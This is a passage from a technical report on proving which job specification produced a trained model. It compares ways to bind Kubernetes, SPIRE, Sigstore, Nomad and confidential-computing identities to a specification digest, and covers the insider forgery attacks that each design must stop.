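The two approaches protect against different events:

| Event | The job signs | The observer signs a digest that the job reported | The observer hashes the output itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the files after the job saves them but before the observer acts | Detected | Detected | Not detected |
| A colleague passes off a model from another job under `trainer` | Not detected | Provenance shows the other specification | Provenance shows the other specification |
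| Malicious code reads the job's credentials | It can sign any file until the token expires | It can report a false digest for this run | It can replace this run's output |
| `train.py` copies a model instead of training one | Not detected | Visible only to someone who reads the code | Visible only to someone who reads the code |

The first row favours a digest that comes from inside the job, because the workers can hash the model before it leaves their memory. The second and third rows favour the observer. An organisation can use both, since SLSA recommends that package systems allow many attestations for one artifact. Tekton advises against publishing two provenance statements for the same artifact because they would confuse users, but an OMS signature and a provenance statement have different purposes.

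For the 21-day job, worker 0 would sign an OMS manifest of the finished model as `trainer`. `job-signer` would verify that signature, hash the files on the output volume and compare the hashes with those in the manifest. If they matched, it would sign provenance that contains the manifest's digest and d. If they didn't, something changed the files after the workers hashed them, and `job-signer` should not sign.

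## Issuing identities that carry the specification digest

When `job-signer` checks the manifest that worker 0 signed, the certificate names only `trainer`, so a colleague's pod could have signed the manifest. If the certificate also contained the specification digest d, the check would show which instructions the signing pod had. Kubernetes, SPIRE and Sigstore don't issue such certificates by default, but a platform team can get d to a verifier in five ways.

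Four of these options put the digest d in the identity itself. A team could build any of them from existing parts, but there is no known deployment for training jobs. The remaining option keeps an ordinary identity and adds a signed record, much as Tekton Chains does for software builds.

### Computing the digest before the pods start

All five designs need a control-plane program, here called `spec-recorder`, that computes d. An admission rule suspends every new Job. Resuming the Job is an update, so it also goes through admission, and `spec-recorder` normally runs then, after the queue controller's last edit. It hashes the Job in canonical form and saves a copy of what it hashed with the Job's UID. If someone later suspends the Job and edits it, resuming it produces a new digest and a second copy.

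Every design also requires trusting the API server, the Job controller and the kubelets. Administrators still have to stop tenants from opening shells in pods, replacing images or requesting tokens for other people's pods.

### A service account for each job

Fulcio keeps the service account's name when it issues a certificate for a Kubernetes token, so the platform can use d as that name:

1. When the researcher submits the Job, `spec-recorder` computes d. It leaves out the `serviceAccountName` field, which will contain the result.
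2. It creates an account named with the 64 hexadecimal characters of d and writes that name into the pod template.
3. A validating webhook recomputes d and rejects the Job if another webhook has changed it in the meantime.
4. An admission rule rejects any other Job or pod that names the account.
5. Worker 0 sends its ordinary token to Fulcio, which copies the account's name into the SAN.
6. The platform deletes the account when the Job ends.

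This works with an unmodified Fulcio. It requires extra trust in `spec-recorder`, which can now create accounts, and in the rule in step 4, without which any colleague could use the account. Giving each job its own namespace, where tenants can't create pods, would make that rule unnecessary. A namespace's name can have at most 63 characters, so d would have to be written in base32, which takes 52 characters, instead of hexadecimal, which takes 64.

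The naming condition holds, and exclusivity holds as long as the rule does, but stability can fail. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change the account in an existing Job, so the platform has to fix d at submission. If a queue controller then lowers the GPU count from 8 to 4, the account still has the name of the 8-GPU specification. The platform would have to forbid such edits and require a new Job instead. Each new account also needs its own link to the cloud role that reads the dataset.

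### A digest in the pod's metadata

SPIRE can copy d into a SPIFFE ID if the platform writes it where SPIRE can read it:

1. An admission rule rejects any Job in which a tenant has set the annotation `attest.example.com/spec-digest`.
2. When the Job first leaves suspension, `spec-recorder` computes d without that annotation and writes the result there, in the pod template.
3. A validating webhook recomputes d, as in the account design.
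4. The Job controller copies the annotation to all 64 pods.
5. SPIRE Controller Manager creates a registration entry for each pod, with d in the SPIFFE ID.
6. Worker 0 requests a JWT-SVID and sends it to Fulcio, which copies the whole SPIFFE ID into the SAN.

An annotation suits this better than a label, because a label's value also has a limit of 63 characters. SPIFFE lets an administrator build the ID from a template that can read all of a pod's metadata, so step 5 needs only a short configuration:

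```yaml
kind: ClusterSPIFFEID
spec:
  spiffeIDTemplate: 'spiffe://{{ .TrustDomain }}/spec/{{ index
    .PodMeta.Annotations "attest.example.com/spec-digest" }}'
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      attest.example.com/attested: "true"
  workloadSelectorTemplates:
  - "k8s:container-name:worker"
```

The last line keeps sidecars from getting the identity. The default installation gives every pod an ID made from its namespace and service account, according to SPIFFE's *Identifiers*. A pod of the 21-day job would then have two IDs, and some programs reliably support only one. The administrator can prevent this by marking the default as a fallback, which SPIRE uses only for pods that match nothing else.

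SPIRL can do the same with annotations whose prefix the administrator has approved. Another variant puts d in a separate token claim. According to Red Hat's *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager*, administrators can configure SPIRE to add workload-related claims to JWT-SVIDs. Fulcio's SPIFFE mapping would drop the claim, so the operator would have to use its configurable mapping for build services instead.

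This design requires trusting SPIRE's server, its agents and the controller that creates the entries. It meets the naming condition, but exclusivity holds only if nobody else can set the annotation. It handles edits made before the Job first starts. The platform should require a new Job for later edits, because *KEP-2926* allowed changes to a template's annotations only before the first start.

### A token issuer that looks up the job

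The platform can also run its own OIDC issuer, here called `job-issuer`, which computes d when a pod asks for a token:

1. Worker 0 sends `job-issuer` its ordinary Kubernetes token, with the audience `job-issuer`.
2. The issuer checks the token with the API server and gets the pod's UID.
3. It fetches the pod, follows the owner reference to the Job, and confirms that the Job's UID matches.
4. It compares the pod with the Job's template, allowing only a known list of additions.
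5. It computes d from the Job, confirms that `spec-recorder` has a copy with that digest, and signs a new token containing d and the Job's UID.
6. A private Fulcio maps the claims to certificate fields, with d in Build Config Digest.

The issuer's signing key becomes as sensitive as the cluster's own, since anyone who controls it can obtain a certificate with any digest. But the design meets the stability condition better than an annotation does. The Job's template can't change while its pods are running, so a digest computed at step 5 always describes the running pods. If someone replaces a pod's image on day 12, the comparison at step 4 fails and the pod gets no more tokens, though a token or certificate it already has can remain valid for a few minutes.

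On a Slurm cluster, the issuer could accept a SPIFFE identity that SPIRE's Slurm attestor ties to a job number, then look up the batch script stored for that job. The issuer would still have to exclude steps that the researcher adds by hand.

### A pod certificate signer that looks up the job

A custom signer for pod certificates can make the same checks. When the kubelet requests a certificate for worker 0, the signer fetches the pod and its Job, compares them, computes d and writes it into the certificate. The sample certificate in KEP-4317 has a custom extension containing the namespace, service account, pod name, pod UID and node name, and a signer could include d in a similar extension.

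The signer trusts its own certificate authority key and the kubelet, which holds the pod's private key. It meets the naming condition directly and the exclusivity condition on the same terms as `job-issuer`. Because the signer checks the pod only at renewal, one-hour certificates give the best stability, but they make a signer outage more disruptive. The kubelet is designed to let the pod become unhealthy if the old certificate expires before a renewal succeeds.

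Fulcio accepts identity tokens, not pod certificates, so the job would have to sign the model directly with the pod's key. The platform would also need to provide its own log and timestamps. It may be better for worker 0 to use the certificate to prove its identity to `job-issuer`, which removes the token that a thief could copy.

### An ordinary identity and a signed record

The last design leaves the identity alone and links it to d elsewhere:

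1. `spec-recorder` writes an entry containing the Job's UID, d and the time, and adds each pod's UID as the Job controller creates it.
2. It signs the entries under its own identity and puts them in an append-only log.
3. Worker 0 signs the model under a SPIFFE ID that contains the Job's UID, since Fulcio drops UIDs from Kubernetes tokens.
4. The verifier reads the UID from the certificate, finds the entry and checks its signature.

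The provenance that `job-signer` writes already contains the Job's UID and d, so it could serve as this record. The deployed precedent is Tekton Chains, whose provenance includes the YAML files that define the pipeline and the build system's settings, according to CD Foundation (2023), which hosts Tekton. A record can therefore contain the full specification instead of a hash.

When the certificate contains only a UID, the verifier depends heavily on the record that links the UID to the specification. Losing the record permanently breaks that link, and whoever controls the record's signing key can attach the UID to another specification. If the certificate contains the digest d, the verifier can use any copy of the specification that hashes to d, whoever supplies it.

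### The designs compared

| Design | Where the verifier finds d | Exclusivity | Stability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account per job | SAN | Needs a rule that reserves the account | Only if nobody may edit the Job | Constructible |
| Digest in pod metadata | SAN, within the SPIFFE ID | Needs a rule that reserves the annotation | Covers edits before the first start | Constructible |
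| Job-aware issuer | Build Config Digest | Needs protection for the link from pod to Job | Checked at every token request | Constructible |
| Pod certificate signer | Extension of the pod certificate | Needs protection for the link from pod to Job | Checked at every renewal | Constructible |
| Signed record | The record, through a UID | Depends on the identity that contains the UID | Holds if the record lists every version | Deployed for builds, constructible for training |

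All of the designs meet the naming condition, though the signed record does so only indirectly. The signed record is the easiest to add to a cluster that already runs SPIRE. For automatic checks, the job-aware issuer is the best choice because it keeps a stable name in the SAN and puts the digest d in a separate field. The account and metadata designs put d in the SAN, so the name changes with every specification.

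### The 21-day job from specification to certificate

To use `job-issuer`, the researcher pins the image and data by digest and requests a token with the issuer's audience. The relevant part of the pod template is:

```yaml
serviceAccountName: trainer
containers:
- name: worker
  image: registry.example.com/finetune@sha256:<image digest>
  command: ["python", "/workspace/train.py",
            "--data-digest", "sha256:<digest of the file list>"]
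  volumeMounts:
  - name: issuer-token
    mountPath: /var/run/issuer
volumes:
- name: issuer-token
  projected:
    sources:
    - serviceAccountToken:
        audience: job-issuer
        expirationSeconds: 600
        path: token
```

Suppose that d, the hash of the whole admitted Job, starts with `7c41` and ends with `9be2`. On day 21, worker 0 hashes the finished model, exchanges its Kubernetes token and receives one with this payload:

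```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://job-issuer.example.com",
  "sub": "research/finetune",
  "aud": "sigstore",
  "iat": 1794960000,
  "exp": 1794960600,                   // ten minutes later
  "namespace": "research",
  "job_name": "finetune",
  "job_uid": "<Job UID>",
  "spec_digest": "sha256:7c41...9be2"
}
```

The operator of the private Fulcio registers the issuer as a build service, because Sigstore requires new program code for any other new kind of issuer. The layout follows GitLab's example for its own tokens:

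```yaml
oidc-issuers:
  https://job-issuer.example.com:
    issuer-url: https://job-issuer.example.com
    client-id: sigstore
    type: ci-provider
    ci-provider: training-cluster
ci-issuer-metadata:
  training-cluster:
    default-template-values:
      url: "https://training.example.com"
    extension-templates:
      build-signer-uri: "{{ .url }}/{{ .namespace }}/{{ .job_name }}"
      build-signer-digest: "spec_digest"
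      build-config-uri: "{{ .url }}/{{ .namespace }}/{{ .job_name }}"
      build-config-digest: "spec_digest"
      run-invocation-uri: "{{ .url }}/jobs/{{ .job_uid }}"
    subject-alternative-name-template: "{{ .url }}/{{ .namespace }}/{{ .job_name }}"
```

According to Sigstore's package documentation, a value in double braces is a template, and a bare name such as `spec_digest` refers to the claim of that name. The name `training-cluster` has to be the same in both places. The build signer and build config fields match because one specification covers both training and signing, which Sigstore allows.

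If a token contains a claim with the same name as a default, Sigstore uses the claim instead. A tenant who could add a claim called `url` could therefore override the `url` default and choose the start of the SAN, so `job-issuer` must never copy claims that tenants name themselves.

Fulcio then issues a certificate with these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| SAN | `https://training.example.com/research/finetune` |
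| `.8` Issuer | `https://job-issuer.example.com` |
| `.9` Build Signer URI | `https://training.example.com/research/finetune` |
| `.10` Build Signer Digest | `sha256:7c41...9be2` |
| `.18` Build Config URI | `https://training.example.com/research/finetune` |
| `.19` Build Config Digest | `sha256:7c41...9be2` |
| `.21` Run Invocation URI | `https://training.example.com/jobs/<Job UID>` |

### A verification policy that uses the digest

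A deployment system could accept the model under this policy, written in no particular tool's format:

```yaml
issuer: https://job-issuer.example.com
san: https://training.example.com/research/finetune
build-config-digest:
- sha256:7c41...9be2
```

Cosign's usual identity options and the examples in Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* cover only the first two lines, so the deployment system needs its own code to compare extension `.19` with the list. Without that check, the policy would accept any Job called `finetune` in `research`, including one that a colleague submits after the researcher deletes the original.

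A reviewer can compute the digest to put on the list before the job runs. The reviewer sends the specification to the API server as a dry run, which applies the defaults and webhooks and returns the result without storing it, then hashes that result with the same procedure as `spec-recorder`. If a queue controller later lowers the GPU count, the digest won't match, and the reviewer can decide whether to approve the 4-GPU version too.

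Someone who examines the model years later doesn't need the list. They read d from the certificate, get the specification from anyone who kept a copy, and check that its hash matches d. They can then read the image digest, the command and the data digest from the specification.

The certificate describes the pods that signed, which may not have done all the training. If someone suspended the Job on day 10, lowered the GPU count and resumed it, the certificate from day 21 contains only the second digest. Signed checkpoints would reveal the change, because those from before the edit would have the first digest in extension `.19` and later ones would have the second. A verifier checking the whole run therefore has to check the chain of checkpoints or the saved copies for that Job's UID.

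### When a colleague copies the label

Suppose a second researcher can create Jobs and pods in `research` and wants to sign a different model as if the 21-day job had produced it.

The colleague could copy the researcher's digest into the metadata of a new Job. This would not work against `job-issuer`, which hashes the Job and ignores any digest that a tenant wrote. It would work against the metadata design if the platform checked only who created each pod, because the Job controller, a trusted program, creates the pods and copies the annotation from the colleague's template. To prevent this, a rule has to inspect the Job itself and reject any digest that a tenant supplied.

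Selecting pods by label has the same weakness. In an example from Istio, SPIRE registers all pods in a namespace that have a certain label. This is harmless because the resulting ID contains only the pod's real namespace and service account, but it would be dangerous if the label also determined the job named in the ID.

A more serious attack on `job-issuer` is to copy the Job's own label. The colleague creates a pod with no owner and puts the researcher's Job UID in `batch.kubernetes.io/controller-uid`, the label that the Job controller uses to find the Job's pods. The controller adopts the pod as a stray worker and writes the researcher's Job into its owner reference. A rule that lets only the Job controller write owner references would permit this, because the Job controller made the change. The controller will soon delete one of the 65 workers to get back to 64, but the colleague's pod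 can request a token first.

An admission rule on the label stops the attack before the pod exists. In Kubernetes' built-in policy language, the core of it is:

```yaml
variables:
- name: fromJobController
  expression: "request.userInfo.username ==
    'system:serviceaccount:kube-system:job-controller'"
validations:
- expression: "variables.fromJobController ||
    !('batch.kubernetes.io/controller-uid' in object.metadata.?labels.orValue({}))"
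- expression: "variables.fromJobController ||
    !object.metadata.?ownerReferences.orValue([]).exists(r, r.kind == 'Job')"
```

These lines reject a new pod that has the Job label or names a Job as its owner, unless the Job controller created it. A similar rule has to stop people adding the label or owner to an existing pod. The platform should also reject Jobs that choose their own pod selector, because such a selector can match pods by any label. The cluster must give the Job controller its own account, because if all controllers share one, a colleague could get another controller, such as the ReplicaSet controller, to create a pod with the copied label.

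The comparison with the template at step 4 of the issuer's procedure is a second defence. To sign a different model, the colleague's pod has to run a different command, so it wouldn't match. The platform shouldn't rely on the comparison alone, because a mistake in the list of permitted additions could let through a container that signs something else.

### Tekton's identity for each task run

Tekton's proposal TEP-0089 is close to the metadata design. It gives a SPIRE identity to each TaskRun, which is one execution of a task in a pipeline. In Tekton's description, the controller creates the TaskRun's pod, waits until it is ready, and registers an identity for it with SPIRE. When the steps finish, a Tekton program inside the pod gets an X.509-SVID and signs the results. Tekton Chains would check those signatures before it writes provenance.

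According to Tekton's package documentation on pkg.go.dev, the controller also signs a hash of the TaskRun's status with its own SVID so that Chains can detect changes made during the run. The platform must fully trust the controller because the setup gives it administrator rights in SPIRE.

The identity identifies a run but doesn't include its instructions. In the package's test client, it consists of the TaskRun's namespace and name, so a verifier would still need a record linking that run to a specification digest. The signature would show that a result came from a particular pod, but wouldn't show that the result was true.

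In August 2026, Tekton's documentation still described the feature as "not yet functional". The SPIRE client was complete, the configuration was in progress, and signing results and checking them in Chains were left for later phases. The documented setup also would not work as written, because it registers a node alias called `allnodes` but sets the controller's parent to `allnode`.

### Nomad's job identifiers

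HashiCorp's *Workload Identity* explains that Nomad, the company's cluster scheduler, already creates a signed token for every task when it places a job on a node. The token contains the namespace, job ID, task name and an allocation ID, which identifies that particular placement. A task can access the token only if the job specification requests it. The specification can also request tokens for outside services, each with its own audience and lifetime, according to HashiCorp's *identity block in the job specification*.

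In an example from HashiCorp, Vault gives database secrets only to Nomad tokens with the job ID `mongo` in the namespace `default`. But the submitter chooses the job ID, and an edited job keeps it, so the rule would admit a new version of `mongo` that runs different code. Jobs that run on a schedule or on demand get a new ID each time, but Nomad builds the token's subject from the parent job's ID, so the subject is the same for every run. HashiCorp restored this behaviour with a bug fix. The allocation ID is narrower and, like a pod's UID, could be linked to a digest through a signed record.

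Nomad can now add other claims as well. The developer allisonlarson (2026), in *Add additional claims to workload identities*, proposed letting an administrator define them for a whole namespace. Nomad fills in the values from the job, so that tenants can't invent claims. The feature came out on June 9, 2026 in version 2.0.3, according to HashiCorp's *Nomad 2.0.x release notes* (2026). An administrator could require a digest in every token with a line such as:

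```
required_extra_claims {
  spec_digest = "${job.meta.spec_digest}"
}
```

This protects the claim's name but not its value, because the submitter writes the job's metadata. A platform program would have to compute the digest and set or check it when the job arrives. Placeholders can also go unfilled. In the proposal's own example, one claim refers to the metadata field `customer`, and the resulting token contains the literal text `${job.meta.customer}`. A verifier must treat an unfilled placeholder as a missing digest.

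With those checks, Nomad could supply the token for the job-aware issuer design without a separate `job-issuer`. Nomad puts the additional claims inside an `extra_claims` object, whereas Sigstore's examples use top-level claims, so an operator should test whether Fulcio's templates can read the nested claims.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has long used a different kind of binding on Borg, its internal cluster system. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) controls which code and configuration may run under a given identity, instead of putting a digest in each identity (Google, 2019). This limits what one employee, or an attacker with that employee's account, can do to user data.

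Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process:

1. The owners of a service write a policy for its identity. Changing the policy requires a code review.
2. Someone submits a job that would run as that identity.
3. Borg's central controller, which is also the certificate authority, asks BAB whether the job meets the policy.
4. If it does, the controller issues the job's certificate and starts it. If not, the job doesn't start, even if the person submitting it has permission to deploy.

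By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the code to its source, that the code comes from a specified place in the source repository, and that the configuration has been through the same review as the code. The configuration includes command-line arguments, which SPIRE's selectors and image signatures don't cover. Google keeps the source for at least 18 months.

BAB meets the exclusivity condition for a set of approved specifications, but it doesn't meet the naming condition for a single specification, because several jobs can share an identity and the certificate shows a receiving service only that the job passed the policy. An internal audit trail records each job's code and configuration. BAB checks running jobs against the current policies at least once a day, but if a job violates them, it notifies the job's owners instead of withdrawing the identity. In an emergency, staff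 can bypass the check if they give a reason, and BAB then logs a snapshot of the code and alerts the security team.

BAB is the most widely deployed of these precedents. Google requires every service on Borg to have a policy, though some policies are permissive, and Borg runs hundreds of thousands of jobs. Google Cloud still presented BAB as its approach in November 2025.

Organisations outside Google have built parts of it. Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ* describes an admission check that verifies image signatures and attestations, which Kubernetes doesn't do itself. This check, like the policies Teleport applies before it issues a SPIFFE identity, covers how the image was built but not which command it will run.

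Google makes an exception for iterative development of machine learning code, which it says is poorly suited to human review before every deployment. It uses other controls there but doesn't describe them. A researcher who tries ten variants of `train.py` in a day can't wait for ten reviews. A training cluster could let those experiments run as `trainer` and reserve a separate identity for runs whose models the organisation plans to release. Only a reviewed specification would qualify for that identity, and `job-issuer` could enforce this by refusing to issue a token for it when the digest isn't on the approved list.

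## Hardware attestation that covers the specification

The software designs, including `job-issuer`, bind an identity to a specification only if nobody has tampered with the API server, the kubelets or the nodes. An administrator with root access to a node could change the training code in a worker's memory on day 12, and the certificate on day 21 would still contain the right digest. Hardware attestation protects against much of this tampering. A processor signs a record of the software that started inside a protected virtual machine, and two existing systems add parts of the job specification to that record.

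### What the processor signs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. For a training job, it would normally be a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has, so the host can run the virtual machine but can't read its memory. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

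Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software started in a confidential virtual machine:

1. The host starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes what the host loads into its memory, including the kernel and the kernel's command line. The result is called a measurement.
2. Software inside the virtual machine asks the processor for a report. The report contains the measurement and a short value that the software chooses, such as the hash of a public key.
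3. The processor's firmware signs the report with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it returns a signed token or releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted dataset.

Google Cloud calls the token-based version the passport model. The virtual machine gets its token from the verifier once and presents it to other services, which don't have to interpret hardware reports.

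The measurement doesn't identify a job, because every job on the cluster can use the same kernel. Both processors therefore have a spare field for the job's configuration, called HOST_DATA on AMD and MRCONFIGID on Intel. The host fills it in when it starts the virtual machine. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* notes that the AMD processor doesn't interpret the value and only copies it into the report. An untrusted host could write a false value, but it would appear in the signed report and the verifier would reject it.

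This changes whom a verifier has to trust:

| Person or component | Does the verifier still have to trust it? |
|---|---|
| The node's administrator and host system | Only to keep the job running, since they can still switch it off |
| The Kubernetes control plane | Not about what ran, because a different pod gives a different report |
| The chip maker | Yes, for the processor's design, its firmware and its signing keys |
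| The verifier that issues the token | Yes, because it could approve a false report |
| The software inside the virtual machine | Yes, because a measurement shows which software started, not whether it is safe |

### Confidential Containers: a policy made from the pod

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential virtual machine. Inside the virtual machine, a program called the Kata agent starts containers at the host's request. The host is untrusted, so the agent checks every request against a policy. A 2025 presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, describes `genpolicy`, a tool that generates this policy from the pod's specification. The policy rejects all requests by default and allows only those that the pod needs.

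The policy is part of a document called the initialisation data, or initdata, which the researcher attaches to the pod template as an annotation. A shortened version for the 21-day job could be:

```toml
version = "0.1.0"
algorithm = "sha256"

[data]
"policy.rego" = '''
package agent_policy

default CreateContainerRequest := false  # refuse, unless the rule below allows it
default ExecProcessRequest := false      # nobody can open a shell
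default ReadStreamRequest := false       # the host can't read the program's output
default SetPolicyRequest := false        # nobody can replace this policy

CreateContainerRequest if {
  input.OCI.Process.Args == ["python", "/workspace/train.py",
    "--data-digest", "sha256:<digest of the file list>"]
  every s in input.storages {
    s.source == "registry.example.com/finetune@sha256:<image digest>"
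  }
}
'''
```

A generated policy is much longer and also has rules for mounts and environment variables. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* recommends the three settings that block shells, output and policy changes. Blocking output stops `kubectl logs` from working, so the researcher needs another way to follow a three-week run.

Edgeless Systems describes how the hash of the initdata gets into the hardware report in Contrast, its product based on the same components. The host starts the virtual machine with the hash in HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID. Before the Kata agent starts, a program inside the virtual machine hashes the initdata it received and compares the result with the value in that field. The pod then sends its hardware report to a central service, the Coordinator, which issues a certificate if the pod's hash is in the manifest, a list of permitted initdata hashes.

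### What the policy hash binds

Let h be the hash of the initdata. It differs from the specification digest d, but the initdata is part of the Job, so anyone who has the specification can compute h and compare it with the hardware report. This meets the naming condition for each pod's contents but not for the Job as a whole, because the policy describes one pod. A Job with 64 workers and a Job with 32 can therefore have the same h.

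The verifier also has to check the policy itself, because the researcher supplies it and a policy that allows everything still has a valid hash. The default policy is permissive, and Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns against using it in production. A verifier can run `genpolicy` on the specification and compare the result with the policy in the initdata, provided the verifier and the researcher use the same version and settings.

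With a strict policy, exclusivity inside the virtual machine is much better than in an ordinary pod. The agent blocks shells, debugging containers and substitute images, even when a cluster administrator requests them. It also blocks any sidecar that a webhook adds after the researcher generates the policy. The pod therefore has to match the submitted specification, and an organisation that needs such sidecars has to generate the policy after admission.

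Exclusivity is weaker outside the virtual machine. Anyone with a suitable server could start the same pod and get a genuine report with the same h, because the report contains no namespace, service account or organisation. The evidence shows what ran but not who ran it, so a verifier who cares about both also needs an ordinary workload identity.

The stability condition holds for the life of the virtual machine, since h is fixed at launch and nobody can replace the policy. If a node fails on day 15, the replacement pod starts in a new virtual machine and has to produce its own report. Some inputs can still vary. The FOSDEM presentation lists environment variables whose names start with `SERVICE_` as an acceptable difference, so `train.py` shouldn't take settings from them. The policy also doesn't cover the files on shared storage, so the job still has to check their hashes, but the host can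 no longer tamper with the code that checks them.

### Confidential Space: the command in an OIDC token

Google's Confidential Space runs one container in a confidential virtual machine, without Kubernetes. For the 21-day job, the researcher would start 64 virtual machines instead of a Job. Google's verification service checks each one and issues an OIDC token. Part of the token for worker 17 could be:

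```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://confidentialcomputing.googleapis.com",
  "aud": "sigstore",
  "hwmodel": "GCP_INTEL_TDX",          // the type of protected hardware
  "swname": "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE",
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",    // hardware debugging is off
  "submods": {
    "confidential_space": {
      "support_attributes": ["LATEST", "STABLE", "USABLE"]  // a production system image
    },
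    "container": {
      "image_digest": "sha256:<image digest>",
      "args": ["python", "/workspace/train.py",
               "--data-digest", "sha256:<digest of the file list>"],
      "env": {"WORKER_INDEX": "17"},
      "env_override": {"WORKER_INDEX": "17"}   // set by whoever started the machine
    },
    "gce": {
      "project_id": "example-research",
      "instance_name": "finetune-17"
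    }
  }
}
```

According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, `args` is the container's full command, including its entrypoint. Neither Kubernetes tokens nor SPIRE's selectors include it.

The token meets the naming condition for the image, command and environment, although it has no single digest of the specification. A verifier can read all three without a copy of the specification. The token doesn't include the number of workers. If someone moves an image tag to a different image, the new digest appears in the tokens of any workers that start afterwards.

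The receiving service's checks determine whether it accepts only the intended training job. The service should require the expected project, because anyone can run the same container in their own Google Cloud project. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives a rule that rejects any token with overridden environment variables. The training job would fail this rule because each worker needs its own index, so the service should allow overrides of `WORKER_INDEX` only.

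The service must also check for `STABLE` in `support_attributes`, because Google offers a debug version of the system image that gives the operator more access. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, warned in a review that an access rule without this check could let a workload on a debug image reach resources in Amazon's cloud. It noted that Google documents the claim but that readers may not realise its importance.

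### Getting the evidence to Fulcio or SPIRE

Contrast and Google both already turn hardware evidence into a credential. Connecting that credential to Sigstore or SPIRE would take extra work, and the last column here is a set of proposals:

| Route | What exists | What a platform would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Google's token to Fulcio | An OIDC token with the image and command | A private Fulcio that accepts Google's issuer and copies the right claims |
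| Hardware report to `job-issuer` | Verifiers that exchange a report for a token | An issuer that matches the report with a specification and adds d |
| Hardware report to SPIRE | Plugins that check cloud documents and TPMs | A plugin for the report, and an agent inside each virtual machine |
| Contrast's certificate to a model signature | Certificates for pods on the manifest | A log and a timestamp service |

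Google Cloud issues attestation tokens in the standard format for outside services, which makes the first route simpler. As with Nomad's extra claims, though, Fulcio's templates might not be able to read the container's details, because they are nested inside `submods`. The command is also a list, which doesn't fit well in a certificate field. `job-issuer` could solve both problems by checking Google's token, finding the matching specification and issuing a simpler token that contains d. Verifiers would then have to trust `job-issuer`, although it could run in a confidential virtual machine and produce its own hardware report.

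SPIRE's usual agent, which runs on the node, can't inspect processes inside a confidential virtual machine. It is also part of the host, which the verifier no longer trusts. An agent inside the virtual machine could instead send the hardware report to the SPIRE server, which would issue an identity for one value of h.

A fifth possibility avoids certificates. After hashing the finished model, worker 0 could ask the processor for a report with the hash of the OMS manifest in the field that software can set, and store the report beside the model. Years later, a verifier could check the chip maker's signature and find the measurement, h and the model's hash in one document. A Google token could serve the same purpose, with the manifest's hash as the requester-supplied value, or nonce. In both cases, the evidence shows that the approved software requested a signature on this model but doesn't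 show that it trained the model.

### Which GPUs can be part of a protected machine

Most of the training happens on GPUs, which are outside the CPU's protected area by default. Red Hat (2026) lists four conditions for including a GPU: it must support confidential computing, have that feature turned on, have a secure connection to the CPU, and be attested before use.

NVIDIA has supported this since its Hopper generation, but the size of the protected group has changed:

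| Hardware | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), standard mode | 1 GPU | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs in one machine | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one machine | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs in one rack | Encrypted |

The first three rows follow *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). NVIDIA confirms the limit of eight for both the B200 and the B300. The last row is from VentureBeat, which describes Vera Rubin, announced in January 2026, as the first platform to protect a whole rack.

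These GPUs also work with Confidential Containers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its Kubernetes design require that, in multi-GPU mode, all of a machine's GPUs belong to one confidential virtual machine. The 21-day job already meets this requirement because it runs one pod with 8 GPUs on each node, but the queue controller's reduction from 8 GPUs to 4 would violate it.

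A GPU produces its own attestation evidence. The checks in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include whether the driver and firmware match NVIDIA's reference values. They show that the GPU is genuine and properly set up, while the evidence about the job comes from the CPU's report. A verifier needs both the GPU evidence and the CPU report, and must know that they came from the same machine.

### Links between machines

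Large training jobs normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA (2025) lists it as unsupported in the operations guide for its protected modes, so data for another machine has to go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to its GPU. The network card is outside the protected area, so the training software has to encrypt this traffic itself.

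Data moves slowly from GPU to CPU because the driver encrypts it on a single processor core. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB per second for each GPU. They didn't measure transfers between machines, but their test of training a 41-billion-parameter model allows a rough estimate. If 64 machines each trained a full copy and combined their gradients (the corrections to the weights) after every step, each GPU's share would be about 10 GB of the 82 GB of 16-bit gradients. The usual method has each GPU send and receive about twice its share, so 20 GB would take at least 2 seconds each way. A step took 15.8 seconds on one machine, so the delay would be noticeable unless the software could overlap it with computation.

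A newer standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid note that their system didn't yet have the hardware and driver support for it.

### How much protection slows training

Two groups published training measurements in June 2026. The last column here applies each slowdown to a run that would otherwise take 21 days:

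| Test | Hardware | Reported cost | Length of a 21-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41B model, 16-bit | 8 × B200 | Steps take 13% longer | 23.7 days |
| 41B model, 8-bit | 8 × B200 | Steps take 24% longer | 26.0 days |
| 43B mixture-of-experts model | 8 × B200 | Steps take 11% longer | 23.3 days |
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 × H200 | Throughput falls 18.0% | 25.6 days |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 × H200 | Throughput falls 32.3% | 31.0 days |
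| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 × B300 | Throughput falls 21.0% | 26.6 days |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 × B300 | Throughput falls 29.7% | 29.9 days |

The first three rows come from Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai. They ran each test twice on the same machine and disk, changing only the protection of the GPUs and the virtual machine. They summarize the training overhead as 10 to 13%, but that range excludes their 8-bit result.

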